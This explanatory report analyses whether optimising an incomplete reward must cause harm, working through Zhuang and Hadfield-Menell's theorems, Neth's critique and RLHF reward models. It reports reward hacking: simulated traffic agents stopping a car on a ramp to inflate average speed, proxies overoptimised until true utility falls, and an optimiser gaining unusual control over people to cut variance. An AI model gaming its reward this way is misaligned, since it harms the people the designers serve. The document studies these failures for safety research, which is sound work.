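# Whether a reward that leaves out relevant features must fail to prevent harm

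## What it means for a reward to leave out a feature and still block a harm

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its behaviour with a number, called the reward, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The person who writes the reward rarely manages to include everything that matters. For example, a city that uses such a system to steer traffic wants short journeys, low emissions, few accidents and quiet side streets, but its reward may cover little besides journey times. Whether the city must do worse on the goals it left out depends on what one means by leaving a feature out, by harm and, above all, by "must".

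Designers can have good reasons to leave gaps in a reward. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares rewards with commercial contracts, which also fail to cover every case. Designers, like people who draft contracts, overlook some circumstances, decide that covering others isn't worth the effort, and encounter features that no known learning technique can handle. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose because they expect to revise the reward once they know more. Economists who study contracts have also found cases where it is better to weaken the incentive for an easily measured task, because a strong one would draw effort away from a task that nobody can measure well.

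### Features, true utility and harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proposed a simple model of rewards that omit relevant features, which the philosopher Sven Neth later took up and criticised in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The model describes a state of the world as a list of n numbers, one for each feature that matters, such as a person's well-being or the amount of beauty in the world. True utility is a function that scores the state by all n numbers. Designers usually cannot write this function down, so they use a simplified reward, called a proxy, that depends on only k of the numbers, with k smaller than n. The remaining numbers are the omitted features. Each feature has a lower bound, the worst value it can physically take. A cost function c expresses the limits on resources, and a state s is feasible only if c(s) ≤ 0.

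Neth gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and resources allow only states where 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each. If the proxy is x alone, maximising it leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, where true utility is about 4.25. That is a drop from 6 if the world started with 3 of each, but a slight rise from 4 if it started with 2 of each.

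Harm here means an outcome whose true utility is below a stated threshold. In this section, the threshold is the true utility of the starting state unless the text names a fixed level. Both cases have the same proxy and end point, so whether harm occurred depends on the threshold. With a fixed level of 5, both would end in harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a fixed level in their definition of costly optimisation.

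A reward blocks a harm if the behaviour it selects stays above the threshold, even if the reward has no term for that harm. For example, a traffic reward that counts only average speed still gives a controller some incentive to avoid collisions, because a collision closes a lane and slows the traffic behind it. The reward protects against collisions only to the extent that they lower average speed.

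### How a reward model comes about

In the traffic example, a person writes the reward. For language models, developers often learn the reward from data, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A policy is the rule a system uses to pick its actions. For a language model, the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible reply to a prompt.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe that became standard, using OpenAI's GPT-3 model. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained the model to imitate them. Labelers then ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for the same prompt. To these rankings the team fitted a second neural network, the reward model, which returns a single number r for a prompt and an output. The fitting procedure makes the difference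 between two such numbers match the log odds that a labeler prefers one output to the other:

P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

In the last step the team trained the language model to produce outputs with a high r. They also subtracted a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model's behaviour before this step. In general form, the training maximises

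E[r] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how much that movement costs. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, the stage at which the proxy score keeps rising while true utility falls.

Labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied their training data about 72% of the time, and those of other labelers about 70% of the time. The models therefore matched the labelers' choices almost as often as the labelers matched one another's, but this is no evidence that those choices covered everything that matters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the method, shows that comparisons can identify only what affects differences in reward. If the two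 outputs in every pair were alike in some feature, the data contain no direct information about what that feature is worth.

In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls the learned reward "at best a proxy objective". He also describes how developers now combine reinforcement learning from human feedback with other methods, notably reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A checker is still a proxy, though, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists programmatic verifiers beside human annotations and AI labels as sources of proxy rewards.

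### Left out, wrongly weighted, or replaced

A proxy can be wrong in different ways, and people often confuse them. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) illustrates its classification with a traffic controller whose true utility combines short commutes with gentle acceleration, because hard acceleration raises carbon emissions.

- **Omission.** The proxy scores commute time and contains no term for acceleration.
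- **Wrong weight.** The proxy contains both terms but gives acceleration, say, a tenth of the weight it deserves.
- **Stand-in.** The proxy scores the average speed of the cars in place of commute time, because the two usually go together and speed is easier to measure.

These categories overlap. Omitting a feature is the same as wrongly giving it a weight of exactly zero. Using a stand-in for commute time omits commute time itself and adds a quantity that nobody wanted for its own sake. Pan and colleagues also have a category for proxies that cover too small an area, as when a city monitors congestion only on highways and so pushes it onto local streets. In the terms used here, that reward omits congestion on local streets.

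A proxy reward can seem well supported by data and still stop matching the true reward during training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a correlated proxy as one that correlates positively with the true reward on the states and actions that a base policy produces. Training changes the behaviour, and the definition doesn't guarantee that the correlation will hold afterwards. In one simulation by Pan and colleagues, a controlled car had to merge onto a highway, and the proxy was average speed. Controllers with large neural networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. This raised average speed, because merging slows the many cars already on the highway, but it also raised average commute time, because the stopped car never reached its destination.

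Deliberately designed rewards can have wrong weights too. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training, but in the final evaluation they asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the team cared about. Early on, they had also asked labelers to judge whether an output was potentially harmful. They dropped that question because it took too much guessing about how people would use the text, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether an output contained violent content. Those questions are stand-ins for harm, but they were used in the evaluation, not in the reward.

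### Objective, filter, penalty

How much damage a faulty proxy can do depends on its job. Suppose the traffic engineers have settled on average speed.

Engineers can make average speed the objective. Training then searches for whatever control rule maximizes it, including rules that no engineer thought of.

The engineers can use the reward as a filter. They take ten control rules from another source, throw out those under which traffic crawls, and keep the rest. The filter rejects rules that score low but does not train anything to score higher. It may let a harmful rule through, since it does not test for the omitted feature, but it creates no pressure towards such a rule.

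They can also turn it into a penalty. The system is trained for another goal, say fuel economy, and its reward falls whenever average speed drops too low. The KL term in the language-model recipe is also a penalty, but an unusual one, because it penalizes only distance from earlier behaviour and contains no description of any harm.

Some methods are hard to classify as either a filter or an objective. Lambert describes rejection sampling, in which a reward model scores many candidate replies and developers train the language model on the selected ones. This resembles filtering, but the training moves the model towards high scores, so the reward is better classed as a mild objective.

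### Russell's "often" and four readings of "necessarily fails"

The best-known short statement of the worry is by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a contribution to an online discussion at Edge.org. He wrote that when a system optimises a function of n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Neth quotes the remark as the intuition behind the argument he examines. Russell's "often" and "may" tend to get lost when others use the remark. For instance, *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* quotes it in support of the broader claim that the best solution to any given problem tends to lie at the extremes.

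*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, questions whether the remark is obviously true even as it stands. A system that maximises widget production gains from controlling as much of the world as it can, while a system that needs to make 15 widgets can do so by ordinary means and leave most other things alone. But the post also describes a problem with modest targets. If the reward is −(w − 15)², where w is the number of widgets, its expected value in a world with random disturbances is −Var(w) − (E[w] − 15)². Ordinary production takes care of the second term. The variance term keeps improving as the variance shrinks towards zero, and pushing it there could again require unusual control over suppliers and over people who might interfere. So a reward with an unremarkable target can still favour "extreme values" of the variance.

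"An incomplete reward necessarily fails to prevent harm" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

| Reading | What it claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Every environment | Optimising any incomplete proxy ends in harm, wherever it happens | One environment in which one incomplete proxy does no harm |
| Some environment | For each incomplete proxy, there is at least one environment where optimising it ends in harm | One incomplete proxy that is safe in all environments |
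| In the limit | Given stated assumptions, harm arrives if optimisation goes on long enough | An error in the proof; a false assumption makes the result irrelevant to the case at hand |
| In practice | Present systems, with the amount of optimisation that developers apply, end in harm | Measurements of such systems that stay above the threshold |

The claim is easiest to test if it is meant to hold in every environment, and that version is false. Neth describes a case in which true utility is x + 2y, the proxy is y alone, and resources allow x + y ≤ 5. If neither feature can go below 0, maximising y drives the omitted feature, x, to its minimum of 0 and raises y to 5. True utility is then 10, the highest possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves say that driving omitted features to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal".

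That counterexample does not refute the other readings. Suppose the true utility and proxy stay the same, but the resource limit from the earlier example, 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, applies again. A world that starts with 3 of each feature has a true utility of 9. Maximising y moves it to x = 0 and y ≈ 4.25, where true utility is about 8.5. The same proxy is therefore harmless in one environment and harmful in another, as the some-environment reading predicts. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) address a closely related reading. They call a proxy unhackable if increasing it can never lower the true reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns the limit reading.

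The in-practice reading has to be tested by experiment, and early results were mixed. Pan and colleagues built nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, and trained agents of different sizes on them. True reward fell in five of the nine cases. By the definitions above, three of the rewards leave out a feature (the political cost of lockdowns, the price of treatment, and traffic away from a merge), and true reward fell in all three. In the four cases where it held up, three rewards used wrong weights and one used a stand-in, though one of the wrongly weighted rewards did lower true reward when the agent trained for longer. Nine hand-built cases from 2022 are not enough to establish how often present systems fail, but they are evidence against treating every fault in a reward as equally dangerous.

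### Indifference, and what harm needs besides

If a proxy reward leaves out feature k, raising or lowering k does not by itself change the proxy score. A system optimizing the proxy therefore gains from lowering k only if doing so frees resources that can raise something the proxy does count. A proxy that gave k the wrong sign would instead reward lowering k even when nothing else improved.

The average-speed reward left out whether the passengers in the car on the ramp reached their destination, but it did not penalise them for getting there. They were stuck because merging would have slowed the other cars. If there had been a second, empty lane to merge into, the same omission would probably have done them no harm.

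Leaving out a feature causes harm only if three other conditions hold. First, some harmful outcome must score better on the proxy than the acceptable alternatives. This condition fails in Neth's x + 2y case under the limit x + y ≤ 5, because the top-scoring outcome is also the best one. It holds in the merging simulation, because blocking the ramp raises average speed.

The system must also be able to reach that outcome. A lower bound can prevent this. In Neth's first example, the world that started with 2 of each feature ended up better off only because beauty could not fall below zero. Limited control can also prevent it. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic controller set acceleration more finely, the proxy score stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell. Neth allows that lack of control might prevent failure, but thinks it unwise to trust that it always will.

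Finally, some process has to lead to the harmful outcome. In the merging simulation, smaller networks trained with the same ramp, cars and average-speed reward learned to merge and slowed the other cars only a little. Either they could not represent the harmful strategy or training did not find it, and the outcome for passengers was the same in both cases. Developers can also stop training early, but Neth points out that convergence results give no rate, so without further assumptions about the path, developers cannot use them to determine how much optimisation is too much.

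## The theorem that optimising an incomplete reward ends in harm

The convergence results come from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who presented them at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2020. One of the conference's referees described the paper as a formal version of Russell's remark about extreme values. With a formal version, we can ask when a system must push omitted features to extreme values and when the result must be harmful. Theorem 1 concerns where the omitted features end up, and Theorem 2 concerns how bad that can be.

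### The assumptions

Neth took the outline of his model from this paper. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write L for the number of features, J for the smaller number included in the proxy, and b_i for the lower bound of feature i. Besides the resource limit C(s) ≤ 0, the theorems need these assumptions.

- The cost function C is continuous and strictly increasing in every feature. More of any feature, with the others held fixed, always uses up more of whatever is scarce.
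- True utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in every feature, so more of a feature is always better.
- The proxy Ũ is continuous and strictly increasing in each of its J features.
- The AI starts in a state s(0) and moves the world along a continuous path s(t) through feasible states. Along this path the proxy score approaches the highest value that any feasible state allows, or grows without limit if there is no highest value.

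The designer can change the world only through the AI. Only the last assumption concerns how the AI works, so the theorems hold for any optimisation method that reaches the proxy's maximum. They also hold however well the designer weighs the J features against one another, as long as at least one feature is missing.

Harm here means true utility below a fixed level u. If u is the true utility of the starting state, harm means an outcome worse than doing nothing.

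### Theorem 1: omitted features end at their lower bounds

If the path converges to some state s*, then for any proxy of the kind described, every omitted feature k is at its lower bound in s*, so s*_k = b_k.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some omitted feature k is still above its lower bound in s*. Lowering k by a small amount ε leaves the proxy score unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on k. It also lowers the cost, because C is strictly increasing in every feature, and this frees resources to raise a feature j that the proxy does count. Since C is continuous, j can be raised by some δ > 0 while the state stays feasible. The proxy score is then higher than it was in s*. But the path was supposed to end at the highest feasible proxy score, so it cannot have converged to s*.

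In Neth's example, happiness x and beauty y are limited by 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and happiness is the proxy. A world with 4 of happiness and 2 of beauty uses all 20 units. Cutting beauty from 2 to 1 frees two units, which raises happiness to about 4.17, so true utility, the sum of the two, drops from 6 to 5.17. Cutting beauty from 1 to 0 raises happiness by only another 0.08. The proof requires only that each trade raise the proxy score, however small the gain in a rewarded feature or large the loss in an omitted one.

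The proof depends mainly on the assumption that C increases strictly in every feature. This guarantees that the AI can always trade some of an omitted feature for more of a rewarded one. If a feature used no scarce resources, lowering it would free none for the other features, and the proof would fail at its second step. A referee of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell complained that "the various component-wise strict increase assumptions are doing a lot of work" and that the paper did not discuss the intuition behind them. The referee restated Theorem 1 as saying that if moving in some direction always makes more available in the other directions, an optimal agent will move as far as it can in that direction. Stated this way, the theorem is nearly obvious, and the interesting question is how often its assumption holds in the world.

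Another referee rejected the set-up because it assumes a general AI that can perform arbitrary tasks, whereas the systems of 2020 had specific, limited tasks. This objection seems too strong. The proof requires that the AI can make one sort of trade for each omitted feature, and a narrow system can do that for the features it controls. For example, a program that ranks posts on a page controls very little of the world, but it controls how much of the page goes to each kind of post.

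Neth points out that the proof does not use true utility, so the theorem covers proxies that people choose because of a correlation. Suppose people care only about x, and use y as a proxy because the two have usually gone together. If both features draw on the same resources, maximising y drives x to its lower bound. This is one explanation of why a correlation that looked reliable can disappear once a system starts to optimise.

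The theorem also applies only if the path converges. A path can fail to converge even when the proxy score settles. If a proxy counts two features equally and both take the same resources to increase, an AI could keep shifting resources back and forth between them for ever without changing its score.

### Theorem 2: how bad the end point can be

To say when the end point is bad, the paper defines a problem as u-costly for a given proxy. The definition has two clauses, which must hold for every path s(t) that the AI might take:

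- if lim sup Ũ(s(t)) = sup Ũ, then lim inf U(s(t)) ≤ u;
- if lim Ũ(s(t)) = sup Ũ, then lim U(s(t)) ≤ u.

Here sup Ũ is the highest proxy score that feasible states allow. The first clause covers paths whose proxy score repeatedly approaches sup Ũ without settling there. On such paths, true utility must repeatedly return to u or lower, or arbitrarily close to u. The second clause covers paths whose proxy score settles at sup Ũ, where true utility must end at u or lower.

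With U and C given, Theorem 2 is an equivalence between two statements.

1. For every real number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
2. For every real number u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on J < L features, and every omitted feature k, there exists a number B such that, if b_k < B, optimisation is u-costly.

B comes last in the order of quantifiers, so it can depend on u, on the proxy and on the omitted feature. In Neth's example, a world that starts with 3 of each feature has a true utility of 6. Maximising happiness leaves that world below 6 if beauty can fall below 2, so B is 2 for u = 6. B is about −4.3 for u = 0 and about −104.3 for u = −100, so worse outcomes require a lower bound on beauty.

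If every feature has a finite lower bound, the loss in any single world is limited. The true utility U increases in every feature, so no state is worse than the one with every feature at its minimum, where U is finite. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write in their introduction that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves the designer "arbitrarily worse off". This is correct only as a statement about a family of worlds in which the bounds get lower and lower.

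The condition on lower bounds is easy to lose. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to an earlier draft of the same paper, includes the condition in Theorem 2, but its commentary on the theorem gives only compactness as the key criterion. The published version lists both. Neth keeps the condition but states it for some omitted feature, whereas the original states it for every omitted feature. The original claim is stronger, because it makes a low enough bound on any one of them sufficient.

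The proof that compactness leads to harm uses the same small trade as the proof of Theorem 1. A state is acceptable if it is feasible and has true utility of at least u. If the acceptable states form a compact set, one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, reducing the omitted feature k slightly and increasing a rewarded feature slightly gives a higher proxy score than any acceptable state has. The new state is feasible if k can go low enough. An AI that gets close enough to the upper limit of the proxy score therefore ends in a state with true utility below u. With u = 6 in the example, the acceptable state with the most happiness has 4 happiness and 2 beauty. If beauty can drop below 2, happiness above 4 is feasible, but every feasible state with that much happiness has true utility below 6.

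Conversely, suppose that for some u the acceptable states do not form a compact set. Then some feature grows or shrinks without limit along a sequence of acceptable states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use such a sequence to build a proxy and a path along which the proxy score rises as far as it can while true utility keeps returning to at least u. So if compactness fails, the guarantee of harm does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy, though optimising others may still cause harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two remedies, an AI that leaves omitted features as they are and a designer who keeps revising the proxy, keep compactness and change other assumptions.

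### What compactness requires

A set of points in this kind of space is compact if it includes its edge and is bounded, meaning it does not extend to infinity in any direction. The set here includes its edge because U and C are continuous, so it is compact if it is bounded.

Neither half of the condition gives a bounded set on its own. The set of states that C allows extends indefinitely downwards, because lowering a feature never breaks the resource limit, and the set of states with true utility at least u extends indefinitely upwards, because increasing a feature always raises true utility. Compactness requires the overlap of the two sets to be bounded, so moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that breaks the resource limit or has true utility below u. This test uses only U and C, not the lower bounds.

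The theorem assumes that gains in other features cannot make up for endless losses in any one feature. If beauty keeps falling, for example, gains in happiness can compensate only for a while. This is a strong assumption about what people value, and Neth objects that it excludes any true utility function with a limit on how bad things can get.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a way to check the condition, using what they call the sensitivity of a feature:

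sensitivity of feature i = (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i)

The sensitivity of feature i is the true utility gained per unit of resources when one spends slightly more on that feature. In the happiness and beauty example, the two sensitivities are equal in a world with 3 of each, so moving a small amount of resources from one to the other barely changes true utility. After the AI has maximised happiness and left no beauty, a unit of resources spent on beauty would add 19 times as much true utility as one spent on happiness, but the proxy does not reflect this difference.

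Proposition 1 of the paper gives three conditions that together ensure compactness:

- the sensitivity of each feature never rises as the feature grows, and tends to 0;
- U and C are additively separable, which means that each is a sum of terms that depend on one feature apiece, so the worth and cost of one feature do not depend on how much there is of another;
- an extra unit of any feature always costs at least some fixed amount η, greater than zero.

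If the state keeps moving in one direction and no feature falls, it eventually requires more resources than are available, so some features must fall while others rise. The sensitivity of the rising features keeps decreasing, while the falling features keep at least the sensitivity they had. Past a certain point, each unit of resources moved from the falling features to the rising ones reduces true utility by at least a fixed amount. The third condition ensures that going further always means moving more resources, so the loss has no limit.

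Sensitivity can decline for two reasons. People may get less out of each extra unit of a feature (diminishing returns), or each extra unit may take more resources than the last. In Neth's example with 2^x + 2^y, each extra unit of happiness or beauty takes more resources, but every unit is worth the same. If both the worth of a unit and the resources it takes stay constant, so does sensitivity. In Neth's x + 2y case, with the limit x + y ≤ 5, the sensitivities are 1 and 2 everywhere, so the first condition fails, and compactness also fails.

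The three conditions are sufficient for compactness but not necessary. Compactness still holds in the 2^x + 2^y example, which breaks the third condition because an extra unit of beauty adds less and less to the sum as beauty falls, with no positive minimum.

The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly publication by the researcher Rohin Shah, summarised the model as an AI dividing a single finite resource, such as money, among the features. In the summary, maximising the proxy is worse than not using the AI if the features' lower bounds are low enough, the features are independent, each unit costs at least a fixed amount, and returns diminish towards zero. The last condition is a little narrower than the paper's, which rising costs can also satisfy.

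### The content-recommendation example

The paper's example is a system that ranks posts or videos for users. Its designers care about four features: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. The model represents users' limited attention and the interface's limited space by requiring that the squares of the four features sum to at most 100.

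Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. In the example, the designers include revenue and engagement quality in the proxy and leave out diversity and well-being. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, which gives high diversity and well-being. As it optimises the proxy, true utility first rises, then flattens out and falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the example for every pair of proxy features, and in each case true utility ended lower than it started.

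If the proxy is an equally weighted sum of the features it counts, optimising it ends with the budget divided equally among those features and the omitted ones at 0.

| Features in the proxy | Value of each at the end | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 5 | 20 |
| Three | about 5.8 | about 17.3 |
| Two | about 7.1 | about 14.1 |
| One | 10 | 10 |

Whether a final true utility of 14.1 counts as harm depends on where the platform starts. A platform that begins with 1 of revenue, 1 of engagement quality, 7 of diversity and 7 of well-being uses its whole budget and has a true utility of 16. If the system steadily moves attention from the last two features to the first two, true utility rises to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls back to 16 when revenue and engagement quality reach 7 each. The proxy score is then 14, about 99% of its maximum of 14.14, so optimisation leaves the platform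 worse off than it began only during the last 1% of the proxy's range. That is surprisingly late for a proxy that counts two features out of four, and it depends on the unbalanced start. A platform that began with 5 of each would lose true utility from the first step.

In a caption, the paper presents this example as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2, but it fails one of them. The set of acceptable states is compact, but the theorem also assumes that C increases strictly in every feature, and a sum of squares decreases as a negative feature rises towards zero. In this model, −3 of community well-being uses as much attention as +3. The system therefore has no reason to push an omitted feature below 0, even if the lower bound is far beneath it, because that would take resources away from the proxy. For any proxy of the kind the theorem covers, the worst end point is a true utility of 10,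 half the best possible. The example illustrates true utility rising and then falling well, but the loss is bounded. Losses that grow as the bounds drop require a cost function that keeps falling as features go below zero, such as the 2^x + 2^y of the happiness example.

The same numbers also help separate the harm due to omitting features from the harm due to weighting them badly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) builds on this model but studies proxies that include every feature and differ from true utility only in how they trade features against each other. It proves that, if the feasible region is bounded, optimising some such proxy lowers true utility to a given level or below exactly when a state that bad lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which one cannot raise any feature without lowering another. In the recommendation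 example, the worst frontier state is a platform with 10 of one feature and none of the rest, so some proxy with all four features does as badly as a proxy with one. A weighted sum comes close. If ad revenue has a weight of 100 and the other features have a weight of 1, the best-scoring state has a true utility of about 10.3, well below the 14.1 that the system reaches with a proxy that omits two features and weights the other two equally.

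A complete proxy can therefore still cause harm if its weights are far off. But Theorem 1 covers every strictly increasing proxy that leaves out a relevant feature, while Cross and colleagues show only that a harmful complete proxy exists. They note that they do not estimate how likely training is to produce one.

### The argument in premises

Neth sets out the reasoning that leads from these results to a general warning about proxies:

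1. Maximising the proxy drives all omitted features to their minimum.
2. It is bad if all omitted features are at their minimum.
3. Therefore, maximising the proxy is bad.

Only the first premise has a proof, Theorem 1, and that proof depends on the model's assumptions, including that the AI maximises its reward. Shah praised the paper's formalisation in the Alignment Newsletter, but in a discussion under the same issue he wrote that maximising expected utility in the real world is not a great model of AI systems "by default".

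The second premise is about what people value and how low the features can fall. It is false in the x + 2y case, so it can't be proved in general. Theorem 2 supports it only where compactness holds and a lower bound is low enough, and both conditions need checking. For example, compactness holds in Neth's world that starts with 2 of happiness and 2 of beauty, but maximising happiness leaves that world worse off than it started only if beauty can fall below about −0.26.

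## Cases in which the omitted feature survives

An incomplete proxy can be harmless in two ways. First, the omitted features may fall to their lower bounds without leaving the world worse than it was, so the premise that minimising them is bad is false. Second, the system may gain nothing by lowering them, so they do not fall, and the premise that optimisation minimises them is false. As before, harm means an outcome worse than the starting state unless the text specifies a fixed level instead.

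### Why compactness is a poor test

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use compactness to explain why minimising omitted features is bad. Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong for this purpose.

Compactness is too weak to guarantee harm because a lower bound can stop the damage. In the happiness and beauty example, the world that starts with 2 of each uses only 8 of its 20 units of resources. If the AI spends the unused resources first, happiness rises to 4 while beauty stays at 2, and true utility climbs from 4 to 6. After that, happiness can grow only at the expense of beauty, and true utility falls to about 4.25 when no beauty is left, which is still slightly more than at the start. The world that starts with 3 of each ends at the same point and loses about 1.75. Compactness holds in both worlds, so it doesn't determine whether true utility rises or falls.

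The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every true utility that has a lower bound. Neth replaces x + y in the example with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which maps the same sums to values between 0 and 1. The states keep their ranking, so the best state is unchanged, and maximising happiness still leaves no beauty. But every state now has a utility above 0, so the feasible states with utility of at least 0 are all the states that the cost function allows. That set extends downwards without end, so it is not compact.

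Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a partial defense against Neth's objection. Their Theorem 2 concerns unbounded losses, which a utility with a floor cannot produce. Their argument also works for one level of utility at a time. In the sigmoid example, the feasible states that reach any given level strictly between 0 and 1 form a compact set, so a low enough bound on beauty still takes true utility below that level. The objection therefore counts against compactness as a general account of when proxies fail, but a small change to the compactness condition would answer it.

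Compactness also fails in Neth's case with true utility x + 2y, proxy y and the limit x + y ≤ 5, because true utility keeps rising as resources move from x to y. Each unit moved loses 1 and gains 2, so every trade that raises the proxy score also raises true utility. Maximizing the proxy therefore pushes x, the omitted feature, as low as it can go, and this improves the outcome. If x can fall to −100 instead of 0, y reaches 105 and true utility ends at 110 instead of 10.

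### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two replacements for compactness. Unlike compactness, both take the lower bounds as they are.

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its lower bound in the starting state, and every feasible state that has this feature at its lower bound is worse than the starting state.

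By Theorem 1, if optimisation converges, it ends with all omitted features at their lower bounds. Under Minimal Balance, no such state is the best one. Under Actual Balance, every such state is worse than the start, so optimising the proxy causes harm.

| | x + y, starting with 2 of each | x + y, starting with 3 of each | x + 2y with x + y ≤ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | holds | holds | fails |
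| Minimal Balance | holds | holds | fails |
| Actual Balance | fails | holds | fails |
| Effect of maximising the proxy | gain of about 0.25 | loss of about 1.75 | reaches the best state |

Compactness and Minimal Balance agree in all three columns, but neither implies the other. The sigmoid example satisfies Minimal Balance and violates compactness. Neth gives an example that satisfies compactness and violates Minimal Balance. True utility is still x + 2y, but the limit is 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20, so the omitted x uses up more of the limit than an equal amount of y. The best state has x = 0 and y ≈ 3.58, and maximising y alone reaches this state.

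Actual Balance is the condition that bears on harm, but it is stronger than necessary. Suppose three features, none of which can fall below 0, have squares that sum to at most 100. True utility is their sum, and the proxy is the first feature alone. A world that starts with 4 of each has a true utility of 12. Maximising the proxy takes it to 10 of the first feature and none of the others, which lowers true utility to 10. Yet Actual Balance fails, because a state with none of the third feature and about 7.07 of each of the others has a true utility of 14.1. It would be enough for the start to have a higher true utility than every feasible state in which *all* the omitted features are at their lower bounds.

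Neth defends Minimal Balance by imagining the features as parties who bargain over a fixed stock of resources. The proxy serves only some of the parties, and a fair settlement would hardly leave all the others with nothing. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a party to a real bargain gets something by being able to refuse to sign, which a feature can't do. In Neth's own example, the best settlement gives x nothing if true utility is x + 2y. The better argument for Minimal Balance is that designers usually leave out a great many features, and the condition requires only that at least one of them should get some resources. The condition therefore becomes less certain as the proxy includes more of the relevant features.

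Neth supports Actual Balance with the parable of Chesterton's Fence, which advises against removing a fence before finding out why somebody built it. There are probably reasons for the present state of the world, so driving everything unmeasured to its minimum would probably make things worse. His example is a university department that maximises its publication count. It may gain by accepting slightly less significant papers, but no number of papers makes up for their having no significance. The argument is convincing where the present state is fairly good, but much less so where people are badly off in every respect. In the happiness and beauty example, a world that starts with equal amounts satisfies Actual Balance only if it has more than about 2.12 of each.

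Both conditions require less precise knowledge of value than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states compare with the starting state. Compactness is an odd test of whether an outcome is bad because, as the sigmoid shows, it can change when true utility is rescaled without changing the order of any two states.

### Two measures of loss

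Neth also defines how much a proxy costs. Let s* be the state that maximises the proxy and s(0) the starting state.

- Ideal proxy loss = (highest feasible true utility) − U(s*)
- Actual proxy loss = U(s(0)) − U(s*)

In the happiness and beauty example, the highest feasible true utility is about 6.64, so the ideal loss is about 2.40 for any starting state. The actual loss is about 1.75 if the world starts with 3 of each and about −0.25 if it starts with 2 of each. Minimal Balance ensures that the ideal loss is positive, and Actual Balance ensures that the actual loss is positive. The ideal loss is always at least as large as the actual loss, since no starting state is better than the best feasible one.

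Neth's rule is that a designer should work out the true utility function if the cost of doing so is no more than the ideal loss, here 2.40. Whether the proxy prevents harm depends instead on the actual loss, and a proxy can fall well short of the best outcome without doing any harm. If several states maximise the proxy, Neth suggests taking the worst of them.

Both numbers compare only end points, so they leave out the true utility of 6 that the world starting with 2 of each can reach along the way. They also depend on the scale. With the sigmoid function, an ideal loss of 2.40 becomes about 0.013, although the ranking of states stays the same.

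### When the rewarded feature needs the omitted one

All of these results assume that lowering an omitted feature always frees something for a rewarded one. In an example invented for this report, an airline's scheduling system controls the number of flights, x, and the number of aircraft inspections, y. No aircraft may fly without an inspection, so x ≤ y. Flights and inspections draw on the same staff, so x + y ≤ 10. Neither can be negative, and the proxy counts only flights.

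With x flights and y inspections, the constraints x ≤ y and x + y ≤ 10 imply 2x ≤ 10. The system can therefore schedule at most 5 flights, and only with exactly 5 inspections. Inspections, the omitted feature, end at 5, although their lower bound is 0 and the proxy gives no credit for them. If the airline started with 1 flight and 2 inspections, optimising flights would more than double the number of inspections.

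The proof of Theorem 1 fails at the step that lowers the omitted feature. If the system cuts inspections from 5 to 4.9, flights must also fall to 4.9. In the theorem's notation, with x flights and y inspections, the feasible states are those where the cost function max(x − y, x + y − 10) is at most 0. When y is below 5, more inspections lower this cost, but the theorem assumes that more of any feature always raises it.

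Harm is still possible when the omitted feature survives. Suppose an airline starts with 1 flight and 9 inspections, and optimizing the proxy leaves it with 5 of each. If true utility is flights plus inspections, this end point has the highest possible value, 10. If each inspection counts twice as much as a flight, utility falls from 19 to 15. The proxy also preserves only as many inspections as the flights need, so if one inspection covered a hundred flights, the airline would end with about 9.9 flights and 0.1 inspections.

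A ceiling on the rewarded feature can also protect the omitted one. If there are only enough passengers to fill 3 flights and the reward counts only full flights, every schedule with 3 flights and between 3 and 7 inspections gets the top score. The reward therefore gives the system no incentive to change the number of inspections within that range.

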